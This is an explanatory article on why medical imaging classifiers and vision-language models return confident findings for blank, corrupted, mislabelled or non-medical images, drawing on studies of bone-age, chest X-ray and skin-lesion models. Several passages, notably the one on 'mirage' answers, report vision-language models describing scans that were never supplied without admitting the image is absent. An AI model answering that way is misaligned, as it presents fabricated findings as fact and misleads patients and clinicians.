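# Medical imaging models that report findings on blank, corrupted or wrong-type images

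## What an invalid image is and how one reaches a model

Medical imaging models are computer programs that take a picture of the body, such as an X-ray, a CT slice or a photograph of a skin lesion, and return a finding, which may be "pneumonia present", a bone age in years or a written diagnosis. Developers build each model for certain kinds of picture. An input is invalid if the model cannot properly read it for its task because the image is missing, blank, corrupted or the wrong kind. Many models still return a finding for such an input.

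A patient may have both a chest and a knee X-rayed in one visit. If someone mixes up the labels, the knee film enters the hospital's archive as a chest film, and the software that sends images to a lung-disease model adds it to the queue. *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2023) centres on this case. The model tested in the paper has one output for each of fourteen chest conditions and one for "no finding", but none for "knee". A radiologist who opens the file will spot the mistake at once, but by then the model may already have marked the patient as an urgent lung case.

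### Two families of model, and how to score them

The chest model in that example is a *classifier*, which turns an image into scores for a fixed list of findings, such as 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.04 for a hernia. A *vision-language model* takes text and images together and answers in text, so a user can attach a scan and ask whether the wrist is broken. Chat assistants that accept pictures are vision-language models. These models can run on text alone, but a classifier needs a grid of pixel values, so if an image fails to arrive, the software either stops or substitutes a blank grid.

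*Training data* are the example images, usually with labels, from which developers fit a model. Wollek and colleagues trained their classifier on 78,468 chest films from a public American collection. Images like the training images are *in-distribution*, and images unlike them are *out-of-distribution*. For an adult chest model, an adult's frontal chest film is in-distribution and an image of a knee is not. Whether an image is in-distribution depends on the model as much as on the image. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020), a Vietnamese collection of adult chest films, excluded children's films, while *PediCXR* (2022), a collection of children's chest films, excluded adults'.

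To turn a score into a report, someone has to set a *threshold*. With a pneumonia threshold of 0.5, a film that scores 0.83 gets a flag and one that scores 0.30 does not. A flag on a patient without pneumonia is a *false alarm*. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so researchers often report the *AUC*, which does not depend on any one threshold. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If the pneumonia film scores higher in nine out of ten random pairs of one pneumonia film and one healthy film, the AUC is 0.9. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

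The same terms apply to checks on the input. An *input-validity check* tests whether the right kind of image has arrived, separately from the diagnosis. A *quality gate* rejects images of the right kind that are too poor to read. An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how much an input differs from the training images and flags it if the score is above a threshold. For this detector, the knee is the positive case, and a false alarm is a good chest film that it holds back. False alarms can outnumber correct ones because invalid images are usually rare. Suppose 10 films in 1,000 are invalid, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the good ones. It holds back about 20 good films, so two alarms in three are false. A system *abstains* when it declines to give a finding, with or without requesting a better image.

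### Five kinds of invalid input

- *Missing.* No image arrives, though the order or the question assumes one.
- *Blank or constant.* A file arrives, but every pixel has the same value, as in an all-black frame.
- *Corrupted or degraded.* The picture is of the right thing, but file damage or poor technique has spoiled it. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, met blurring, low contrast, excessive sharpness, scratches, lost pixels and wide empty margins.
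- *Wrong body part or view.* The technique is right and the subject is not: a knee for a chest, or a side-on (lateral) chest film for a model built to read frontal ones.
- *Wrong modality, or not medical at all.* A modality is an imaging technique, such as X-ray, CT or MRI. An MRI slice sent to an X-ray model belongs here, and so does a photograph of a flower.

How likely a model is to receive each kind of invalid image depends on where it is used. Wollek and colleagues argue that a hospital's chest model will receive X-rays of other body parts, because people sort X-rays by error-prone tags, but should never receive a holiday photograph, because photographs do not pass through a radiology department's image pipeline. Users of a chat assistant can attach any image. Even a good scan can be the wrong one for the question, which is why *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) treats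 an unrelated scan as invalid evidence alongside a blank image.

### From the scanner to the model

Hospitals store most scans in a standard format called DICOM. Each file has a header whose fields, or "tags", describe the patient, the examination and the image. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, a white paper from a 2016 meeting, warns that these fields may be wrong or blank, but that such faults seldom hinder a person viewing the scan. The faults matter much more when software uses the header to decide where to send the scan.

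Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe such a route at the Mayo Clinic, where 17 in-house algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. After the scan, a router compares each header with a set of rules to determine which algorithms, if any, should run on each series (one set of images within an examination). A second program starts the matching algorithm, passes it the location of the images, and sends the results back to the archive where radiologists view them. The routing rules use the header text and don't check it against the pixels, so the wrong image with a well-formed header satisfies them.

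Header errors, such as a mislabelled knee image or a lateral film recorded as frontal, start at the scanner. Staff often choose a preset examination protocol, which sets the imaging parameters and can fill in the body-part tag. Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues (2002), in *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization*, surveyed two CT and two MRI scanners at Aachen University Hospital and found that staff often used a protocol meant for another purpose because it gave a better picture, but left the tag unchanged. More than twenty years later, *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* attributes inaccurate body-region entries to the same practice. In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025) give manual entry as another cause.

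A model can receive the wrong series even from the right examination. A brain scan often comes with a localizer, a quick preliminary image that staff use to plan the rest. *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data*, which describes a Scottish national archive, reports a check in which people annotated about 700 images by hand. They got the modality wrong in 29 cases because the series held a single localizer slice or no brain. Four more images were unreadable because of errors during scanning. A lone localizer slice also gives a model that expects a full brain little information to work with.

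Images can also be lost as they pass between software systems. At the Mayo Clinic, someone changed the description of an MRI series, the routing rule no longer matched, and weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve-fibre pathways fell to zero. A change in technical architecture also cut a prostate algorithm's runs to zero. Neither failure produced a false finding, because the algorithms didn't run. Partial loss is riskier because the model can still analyse the images that arrive. A standard mammogram has four images, two of each breast, and the monitoring scheme in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* has a category for studies in which the model analysed only one, two or three of them. The scheme advised the developer to investigate once such studies exceeded 10% of a month's total.

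File corruption looks rarer, at least in published collections. Mitsuyama and colleagues discarded 22 corrupted images from PadChest, a Spanish set of about 160,000 chest X-rays. Its publishers had already prepared the set for release, so corruption may well be more common in a live feed.

When patients and doctors use a chat assistant, their images bypass the router and the header rules. They choose a file from a phone or a desktop, and they can choose the wrong one, forget to attach it, or have the upload fail. Some vision-language models describe a scan even when no image arrives.

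### How often the labels are wrong

Nguyen and colleagues sought chest X-rays from the archives of two hospitals in Vietnam and collected more than 100,000 files. Most were the adult, back-to-front films they wanted, but a "significant amount" were children's films, lateral views, poor-quality images, images from other modalities, or images of other body parts. They attribute the images of other body parts to mismatched DICOM tags. A small neural network filtered out the unwanted files, and ten people then reviewed the images and caught outliers the network had missed. The paper gives no count. The raw files for PediCXR also included abdominal and spine films.

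Other groups counted labelling errors. Mitsuyama and colleagues had two radiologists review the labels on X-rays from two institutions. In *Systematic Detection and Correction of DICOM Label Discrepancies*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) ran a view classifier on almost 2.5 million chest images at Emory University. Selby and colleagues compared headers with expert labels on films from several countries. The chest figures in the table concern the projection, the direction of the X-ray beam, which can be front to back (AP), back to front (PA) or from the side (lateral).

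| Study | Images | Fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gueld and colleagues | 580 CT or MRI images | False body-part tag | 15.5% |
| Gueld and colleagues, a year later | 562 CT or MRI images | False body-part tag | 15.3% |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues, institution A | 297,846 X-rays | Body-part label needed correction | 3.9% |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues, institution B | 91,490 X-rays | Body-part label needed correction | 12.8% |
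| Mitsuyama and colleagues, institution A | 87,510 chest X-rays | Projection label needed correction | 3.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 2,486,502 chest X-rays | Lateral film tagged as AP | 1.87% |
| Selby and colleagues | 22,274 chest X-rays | Series description names no projection | 43.5% |
| Selby and colleagues | 12,580 chest X-rays with a projection named | Lateral film described as frontal | 2.9% |

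These rates don't measure how often knees reach chest models. The 12.8% counts every correction among six body regions, including abdomens filed as pelvises. The second institution's rate was more than three times the first's, which shows how much hospitals can differ. Li and colleagues' 1.87% is more relevant, because a model for frontal films would receive exactly those images if a router relied on the tag. But that is a percentage of all chest images, and the share among films tagged AP must be higher. The Aachen figures are old, and only one of the four scanners there filled in the body-part tag. None of the counts comes from the input queue of a working diagnostic model, so any estimate of how often such a model receives the wrong image is a guess. A few films in a hundred is a plausible order of magnitude where routing relies on tags alone.

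### Three senses of "confident"

Researchers often call a model "confident" about an invalid image, but they use the word in different senses. Wollek and colleagues mean a high probability score, such as 0.95 for pneumonia on the knee film. Others mean that the model returned a result without a warning. A bone-age program that returns "11 years" for a chest film, with no error message, is confident in this second sense even if it computes no probability.

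The third sense concerns wording. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) count a vision-language model's answer as a *mirage* when it describes an image that nobody supplied and does not express uncertainty, admit an assumption or mention that the image is absent. They judge only the text of the answer, not the model's internal probabilities.

An output can easily be much more confident in one sense than in another. If a classifier scores the knee image at 0.55, just over a threshold of 0.5, it puts an unqualified flag on a worklist, which is confident in the second sense but barely so in the first. A remedy for one sense may also not help with the others, because training a chatbot to hedge its wording does not change a score that goes straight into a queue.

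### Who could be harmed

A false finding most obviously harms the patient, as it can lead to further scans, a biopsy or treatment for a disease that the patient does not have. Vision-language models tend towards this kind of error. When Asadi and colleagues asked a model for diagnoses without giving it an image, its answers were weighted towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

False reassurance is harder to notice. A blank or badly exposed film may score low on every disease, and a low score looks like a normal result. In the mammogram case, a tumour visible in only one of the four images goes unreported if the software dropped that image. A label mix-up can also affect two films. If the knee film went to the chest model, the patient's real chest film may be archived as "knee", where no lung model will ever receive it.

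An invalid image can also delay care for patients whose own images were good. Hospitals use some models to sort the worklist so that radiologists read the likely emergencies first. Wollek and colleagues point out that a knee X-ray with a high lung-disease score moves up that list and pushes other patients down, perhaps including someone with a collapsed lung, who waits longer until a person finds the error. They also expect repeated mistakes of this sort to make physicians distrust the model and stop using it, even for the X-rays it reads well.

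## Why an image classifier returns a finding for any picture

A chest X-ray classifier scores a knee X-ray because its calculation accepts any grid of numbers and can output only scores for the findings on its list. Developers can add a check for unsuitable images before or after the calculation, but the calculation itself does not include one.

### From pixels to logits

Most of the classifiers in this section are convolutional neural networks. Such a network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Developers fit its multipliers, called *weights*, and its added constants, called *biases*, to the training data. An image goes through it in five steps:

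1. *Resizing.* Software scales the image to a fixed size, such as 500 by 500 pixels. A knee, a chest and a flower then all have the same number of pixels.
2. *Normalisation.* Software subtracts an average brightness from every pixel and divides by a typical spread, so that the values centre near zero.
3. *Features.* Small filters slide over the picture, and each gives a large value where it meets a certain pattern. Early filters respond to edges and later ones to combinations of edges. Between layers, most networks apply a function called *ReLU*, which replaces negative values with zero.
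4. *Logits.* The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a bias. This gives one raw number, a *logit*, for each finding. A logit can be any positive or negative number.
5. *Scores.* A final formula, softmax or sigmoid, turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1.

The features a classifier uses may not be the ones a radiologist would look for. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes an image classifier that reached over 90% confidence mainly from the borders of pictures, without relying on the object. A knee film has bright bone, soft-tissue edges and a dark background, so filters fitted to ribs and lungs will respond to parts of it. The last layer adds up those responses as it would for a chest film.

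### Why no score means "not a valid image"

Developers use *softmax* when the findings exclude one another, as when a skin lesion is either a mole or a melanoma. For $K$ findings with logits $z_1$ to $z_K$, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the score of finding $k$ as

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If three findings have logits (2, 0, 0), softmax gives the first a score of 7.39 / 9.39, or about 0.79, because $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1. The other two score about 0.11 each. With logits (10, 0, 0), the first finding scores more than 0.999.

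Softmax scores always add up to 1, even if an image shows none of the three findings. Softmax also uses only the differences between logits, so logits of (−8, −10, −10) give the first finding the same score, 0.79, as (2, 0, 0). Low logits for all three findings might indicate that the image matches none of them, but the softmax scores don't preserve that information.

A chest patient can have pneumonia and fluid around the lung at once, so chest models usually apply a *sigmoid* to each logit separately:

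$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 2 to a score of 0.88, a logit of 0 to 0.5, and a logit of −4 to 0.02. The scores for different findings need not add up to 1, so an image that matches none of them can score low on all of them, as a healthy chest does. A high score on the "no finding" output of Wollek and colleagues' model also means a normal chest film. A blank frame is therefore reported as showing either disease or a normal chest, whatever its scores.

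Some models do not produce scores. *Report of clinical bone age assessment using deep learning* describes a network that Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2021) built for children in Taiwan. The network ends in a single unit whose value is the bone age. ReLU keeps that value from falling below zero, and the network has no other output that could indicate uncertainty.

The standard remedy is a *reject option*. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes adding a label that means "rejected" and a rule for when to use it. The paper distinguishes *ambiguity* rejection, for images whose listed classes are hard to tell apart, from *novelty* rejection, for images unlike all or most of the training data. A knee film calls for novelty rejection. However, the paper's own rule compares the highest class score with a threshold, and a knee film that scores 0.95 for pneumonia would pass.

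### What a blank image becomes

Suppose black is 0 and white is 1, and the training images had an average brightness of 0.5 and a spread of 0.25. Normalisation turns every pixel of an all-black frame into (0 − 0.5) / 0.25, which is −2. Every pixel of an all-white frame becomes +2, and a uniform mid-grey frame becomes a grid of zeros.

Some software uses each image's own average and spread instead. A constant image has no spread, so the calculation divides zero by zero. The program may stop or fill the grid with undefined values, and either would reveal the fault. Programmers often prevent this by adding a tiny number to the divisor. Every constant image, black or white, then becomes a grid of zeros and continues through the network.

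The zero grid is the easiest input to trace. Each filter in the first layer multiplies the zeros by its weights, which leaves only its bias. The second layer multiplies those biases by its own weights and adds its own biases, and so on to the logits. If the pneumonia logit is 0.8, the sigmoid gives 0.69, and the model flags the blank frame at a threshold of 0.5. If the logit is −3, the frame scores 0.05 and is classified as healthy. The only difference for the black frame at −2 is that each filter in the first layer outputs −2 times the sum of its weights, plus its bias.

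A trained network therefore gives the same blank frame the same score every time, but a second network trained on the same data from a different random start may give it a different score. Developers do not choose this score and will not know it unless they run a blank frame through the model.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant. This constant is usually close to the best single guess the network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training set. If 5% of the training films showed pneumonia, a very unfamiliar picture would tend to score about 0.05 for pneumonia.

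They tested this on eight datasets of images and text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier it was to tell them apart, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant. They also traced the cause in two small networks. Unfamiliar inputs fit the weights of the later layers poorly, so the signal from the image shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate. The pattern had exceptions, such as images altered on purpose to mislead the network. One dataset had images of skin lesions, but none had X-rays or other scans.

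Kang and colleagues call the constant the most cautious prediction available, which is true in the sense that it ignores an image the network cannot interpret. But it offers little protection in a clinic, where a default of 0.05 for pneumonia looks like the result for a healthy chest. Developers also often collect extra examples of disease so that a model has enough to learn from, which raises the default, perhaps past the threshold for a flag.

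### The theorem about distant inputs

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input to a ReLU network is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the softmax score of some class approaches 1.

The proof relies on the fact that each ReLU unit either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula that multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds a constant. These patterns divide the possible inputs into flat-sided regions, each with its own formula. When an image is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, each logit changes linearly with $\alpha$, and different classes have different slopes.

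Suppose two logits in this last region are $3\alpha + 1$ and $\alpha + 5$. At $\alpha = 2$ both are 7, and softmax gives each class 0.5. At $\alpha = 10$ they are 31 and 15, and the first class scores more than 0.999999. The gap between the logits keeps growing without limit as $\alpha$ increases. The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical slopes, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

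The theorem rules out some easy fixes. Dividing all the logits by a constant does not help, because the gap outgrows any constant. Neither does rejecting images with a low top score, because these inputs have very high top scores. The fault is specific to this type of network. The paper also proves that radial basis function networks, an older design that scores an input by its distance from stored examples, give all classes nearly equal scores when the input is far from the training data.

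The theorem does not settle what happens to a blank image, because it concerns inputs multiplied without limit, and pixel values stop at white. An all-black frame consists of zeros, so multiplying it leaves it unchanged. Normalisation shifts those zeros to another value, such as −2, but that value is also bounded. Hein and colleagues themselves note that images lie within fixed limits, so the theorem "does not directly apply" to them.

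They add that images with bounded pixel values can still produce high scores. To try to prevent this, they fill half of each training batch with noise images and penalise the network for favouring any class on them. The stronger version also searches near each noise image for the variant that gets the highest score and trains on that one. Confidence fell on noise and on unrelated picture collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. The tests used handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs, not medical images.

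The two papers are compatible. The theorem concerns inputs that no camera or scanner could produce, while Kang and colleagues observed only an average trend across real and altered pictures. Individual pictures can still get very high scores despite a drift towards the average. The theorem matters for medical models mainly because it shows that a ReLU network's design does not force confidence down as inputs become stranger.

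### Why calibration does not help

A developer may reply that the model's probabilities have been checked. A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

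Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of their day were more confident than accurate. To correct this, they recommend *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number $T$ that the developer fits on held-out images. With $T = 2$, the logits (10, 0, 0) become (5, 0, 0), and the top score drops from over 0.999 to 0.987, but the order of the classes does not change.

The definition of calibration describes an average over a population of images, and Guo and colleagues state that their methods assume the training, held-out and test images all come from the same distribution. A knee film given to a chest X-ray model violates that assumption. If a softmax model has no class for knees, its top-ranked class is always wrong for a knee film, so a score of 0.8 cannot mean an 80% chance of being right. A routine calibration check would not expose the problem either. If 10 images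 in 1,000 are invalid and all 10 get a wrong finding at 0.95, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

Calibration often fails under much milder changes. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019) compared methods on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found that the usual corrections made after training fell short. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell melanomas from moles and calibrated them on held-out images. On valid skin photographs of the same two conditions from a veterans' telemedicine service, the main model's scores implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%.

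Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* The models covered eight tasks, four of them medical, using mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. For single models, calibration held up best under a change of scanner, hospital or population when the images used for calibration included a few unrelated pictures, in this case photographs of textures. Adding these pictures often worsened calibration on familiar images. The test images still had a correct answer on the model's list, so the study did not measure what the models reported for a picture of the wrong kind.

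### A bone-age program shown flowers and cars

Doctors estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the left hand to see whether the skeleton is maturing on schedule. Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested 16Bit Bone Age, a free web program for this task, in *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?* The program's network, trained on 12,612 hand X-rays from two American hospitals, had won the Radiological Society of North America's 2017 contest, where its estimates differed from the radiologists' by 4.3 months on average.

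The researchers uploaded 50 images in each of eight categories. Children's left hands were the only suitable category. The other seven were children's elbows, adult chests, street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses. For each image, they noted whether the program rejected it or gave a warning, and how long it took.

The algorithm returned a bone age for all 400 images and did not reject or give a warning for any of the 350 unsuitable ones. It took about 1.1 seconds on average for both hands and flowers. Yi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did not "hesitate", but any such network would be expected to take the same time for each image. After resizing, every picture goes through the same number of multiplications, so the processing time could not show whether the picture was of a hand.

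Perhaps the network had learned something about children's bones in general, in which case an age from an elbow might be worth having. Two follow-up tests addressed this:

| Follow-up images | Children's true ages | Bone ages returned |
|---|---|---|
| 50 elbow X-rays | 1 to 18 years, average 10.3 | 1.1 to 9.3 years, average 5.2 |
| 50 chest X-rays | 1 to 5 years | 3.5 to 15.3 years, average 11.2 |

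The program underestimated age from elbow X-rays by about five years on average. From chest X-rays, it estimated that 49 of 50 small children were older than five. The comparison used the children's calendar ages because no hand X-rays from the same dates were available. Calendar age and bone age are close in healthy populations, so the difference between them cannot explain errors this large.

In the follow-ups, the network computed a different age from each picture instead of falling back on one default for everything unfamiliar. The two averages are six years apart, and the ages within each group vary widely. Most of the ages were also plausible, so a doctor who saw only "11 years" on a report would have no reason to suspect that the image showed a toddler's chest.

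The study covers only the free version of one program, whose website did not tell users to upload only left hands. The program returned an age without a confidence score. The company also sold a version called Physis, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge may have had a check for unsuitable images. Another bone-age program, BoneXpert, validates its own results and rejects about 0.4% of images, according to *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*.

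### The cat and the COVID-19 classifier

Yi and colleagues mention a similar case, in which networks trained to find COVID-19 on chest X-rays gave that diagnosis, with high confidence, to a photograph of a cat. The story became popular, but its source is weak. It comes from a June 2020 manuscript, "Can Your AI Differentiate Cats from Covid-19?", by Ankur Mallick and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Improbable Research's *Dead Salmon Spirit* (2020) publicised it on 16 June. A day later the site added a note in which one author wrote that the study "has been retracted" and that the workshop named on its first page had not hosted it. The note, as the site relays it, gives no reason.

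*Cats Cured of Covid*, a news item about the work, reports that a standard network mistook about 2,500 of 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs for COVID-19, while the researchers' own method mistook 1,000 with high confidence. The researchers withdrew the manuscript, so these figures should carry little weight. Even if the figures are accurate, the standard network did not diagnose COVID-19 in about nine out of ten pictures.

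In July 2020, Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis*, retrained the last layer of a network already trained on everyday photographs, using 275 X-rays with COVID-19 and 76 without. They then tested it on X-rays of shoulders and hands, which are a more realistic test than cats. The standard network misclassified some of them with high confidence, including a shoulder that it classified as COVID-19.

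Two designs meant to show uncertainty also made many high-confidence predictions on the limb images. A Bayesian neural network works with a range of plausible values for each weight, and a deep ensemble averages several separately trained networks. Disagreement among those values or networks is supposed to lower confidence on strange inputs, but with so little training data it did not lower confidence enough. The researchers' method, which compares an image with stored training examples, made far fewer high-confidence predictions on the limbs.

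The mix of training images may be part of the explanation. COVID-19 films made up 275 of the 351 images, or 78%. If the network's scores drifted towards their training average on unfamiliar pictures, as Kang and colleagues would predict, it would give an image of a shoulder a COVID-19 score of about 0.78 without having detected anything in it. Mallick and colleagues did not test this. They blame the small training set, but their results do not show how a model trained on tens of thousands of films would behave.

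### Skin conditions that were not on the list

Tests on skin lesions are larger and better documented, but they concern a slightly different problem. The photographs are of the right type and quality but show a disease that is not on the model's list. The cause is the same, because softmax must divide a total probability of 1 among the listed diseases.

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a public contest with 25,331 training images of eight skin conditions, taken through a dermatoscope, a type of magnifying lens. ISIC told the teams in advance that the test would also include a class of outliers, absent from the training data, which their systems "must be able to identify". The contest was a harder test of the technology than Yi's experiment because the teams could prepare for the outliers.

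In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the entries of 64 teams. On average, the 25 best algorithms put only 11% of the outliers in the right class, which is what random guessing among nine classes would achieve. The algorithms labelled 47.1% of the outliers as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Most of the outliers were harmless, chiefly scars and inflamed skin. If doctors had acted on the output, nearly half of these patients might have had a needless biopsy.

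The algorithms picked the listed disease that looked most similar to the image, which is what their training had rewarded. They classified 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, probably because both are often pink. They most often classified normal variants, which include patches of darker skin, as melanoma.

For the ninth class, the winning team collected its own pictures of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other harmless changes, and trained a model on them as examples of "none of the above". Its algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the outliers. The extra pictures evidently did not resemble the conditions in the test closely enough, and any "reject" class built from examples will face the same difficulty.

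The task was also hard for people. Eighteen dermatologists classified a sample of the test images and correctly identified 26% of the outliers, against 6% for the algorithms on average. The algorithms did worse on outliers even though they outperformed the dermatologists on most of the eight conditions in the training data.

Young and colleagues gave their melanoma-or-mole network images of two other conditions, actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage) and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless wart-like growth). The network was less confident about these than about moles, as it should be, but its confidence in calling them melanoma did not differ significantly from its confidence on real melanomas. No confidence threshold could have excluded the two unfamiliar conditions without also excluding many of the melanomas. The researchers also trained networks with a built-in option to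 abstain, and these abstained on the unfamiliar conditions no more often than on melanomas.

Later work has often excluded images that fall outside the trained conditions. The contest's test set has 8,238 images, and *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 of them, a quarter, as outliers. In 2026, *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* left them out and tested on the remaining 6,191, because its model covered only the eight trained conditions. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, from 2025, dropped images labelled "unknown" as unsuitable for classification. This is reasonable for comparing models on known diseases, but the resulting accuracy figures don't show how a model performs on patients with other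 conditions, such as scars or eczema.

*Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) adds rejection to a chest X-ray classifier, and cites an earlier finding that standard convolutional networks often cannot express the uncertainty caused by a lack of relevant training data. Vision-language models that must answer yes or no have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) measured an average confidence of about 0.79 on black images and 0.90 on medical images that did not match the question.

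There is little evidence about products in clinical use. Yi and colleagues tested a free web program, Combalia and colleagues tested contest entries, and the other two groups tested networks they had trained themselves. Young and colleagues noted in 2021 that AI tools had already been approved for clinical use without published reports of stress tests like theirs. A product may well have an input check that these research models lacked, but a buyer cannot infer that from its accuracy on valid images. The buyer would have to ask the manufacturer or test the product on a blank image and an image of a knee.

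## Degraded scans and the gates that reject them

A degraded scan is the right type of image but has lost some of the detail a reader needs. The patient may have moved, the exposure may have been poor, someone may have cropped the image or compressed it too much, or part of a CT series may be missing. Unlike a knee film, a blurred chest film still has a correct answer among the findings a chest model can report, so the model may get it right. Testing is needed to establish how degraded a scan can be before the model's findings become worthless.

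### What lost detail does to a score

Suppose a chest model's logit for a lung nodule depends on one feature, which responds to small bright spots. The last layer multiplies the response by 2.5 and subtracts 3. A clear nodule gives a response of 2, so the logit is 2 and the score is 0.88. Blur spreads the spot into its surroundings and cuts the response to 0.4, which lowers the logit to −2 and the score to 0.12.

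A score of 0.12 implies an 88% chance that there is no nodule, rather than uncertainty, so the model assigns the wrong answer as high a probability as it assigned the right one. The last layer receives only a weak response, which a healthy lung also produces, and nothing in the calculation separates the two cases.

Missing CT slices have the same effect as an image missing from a mammogram. If a model reports the highest score of any slice and the only slice showing the tumour is missing, it reports the highest score from the healthy slices instead.

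Damage can also create false signs of disease. In this example, a healthy film that gives no response scores 0.05, but if noise adds enough bright specks to raise the response to 2, the film scores 0.88. False signs also occur naturally in retinal photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) explains that the inner surface of a young person's retina often reflects light strongly, and that software can mistake the reflections for the fatty deposits of diabetic eye disease.

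Image damage that shifts every score in the same direction can make a model misclassify images without changing its AUC, so a test that reports only the AUC would not reveal the errors. Suppose two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.7, two moles score 0.4 and 0.2, and blur halves all four scores. The melanomas still rank above the moles, so the AUC remains 1.0. But the melanomas now score 0.45 and 0.35, and a threshold of 0.5 misses both.

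### Chest films photographed with a phone

Doctors already photograph X-rays with their phones to get a second opinion, and a model that could read these photographs would not need a link to the hospital's archive. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) took eight chest X-ray models that different groups had entered in a public contest and tested them on photographs of X-rays without retraining them. A physician displayed 668 X-rays from 500 patients on an ordinary computer monitor and photographed each one within five seconds. Some photographs were slightly tilted or had glare or moiré, the ripple pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen.

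The researchers scored five findings with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. All eight models did significantly worse on the photographs, but their average score fell only from 0.570 to 0.534. Enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs accounted for most of the loss, while the score for fluid in the lungs (oedema) hardly changed. Three radiologists averaged 0.568. On the photographs, three models did significantly worse than the radiologists, and the other five did not differ significantly.

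These models tolerated some degradation, but the radiologists had the original X-rays, so the comparison does not show how well people read the photographs. The physician also had instructions to hold the camera steady and centre the lungs. A hurried photograph of a film against a window would probably be worse, and the study does not show how much worse a picture must get before the models fail.

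### A hand X-ray turned upside down

16Bit Bone Age, which returned ages for flowers and cars, also failed on some images of real hands. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, summarise a stress test in which they altered hand X-rays and compared the program's answers before and after. They used 1,425 images from the contest the program won and 1,202 from a separate collection, the Digital Hand Atlas. The changes included rotating and flipping the images, adjusting brightness and contrast, lowering the resolution, and swapping black and white.

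The program did about equally well on the unaltered images in both collections. *Stress testing deep learning models*, a summary of the journal paper, reports that 15 of 21 kinds of alteration significantly increased the error and none significantly reduced it. Flipping the hand left to right, changing the contrast or adding an "L" marker made no difference on the contest's images but raised the error on the other collection's.

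AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports that turning the image upside down lowered the average predicted bone age from 135.2 months to 97.8 and raised the average error from 6.9 months to 45.2. Errors large enough to change the diagnosis, for instance from normal to delayed growth, became 30% more common.

Rotating or inverting an image destroys no information, because either change can be reversed. The program failed because the pixels were in an unfamiliar arrangement, and a gate that measured only sharpness or noise would have accepted these images. The predictions for upside-down images were well below the average bone age in the contest's images, about 127 months, so here, as with the elbows and chests, the program did not default to a typical age.

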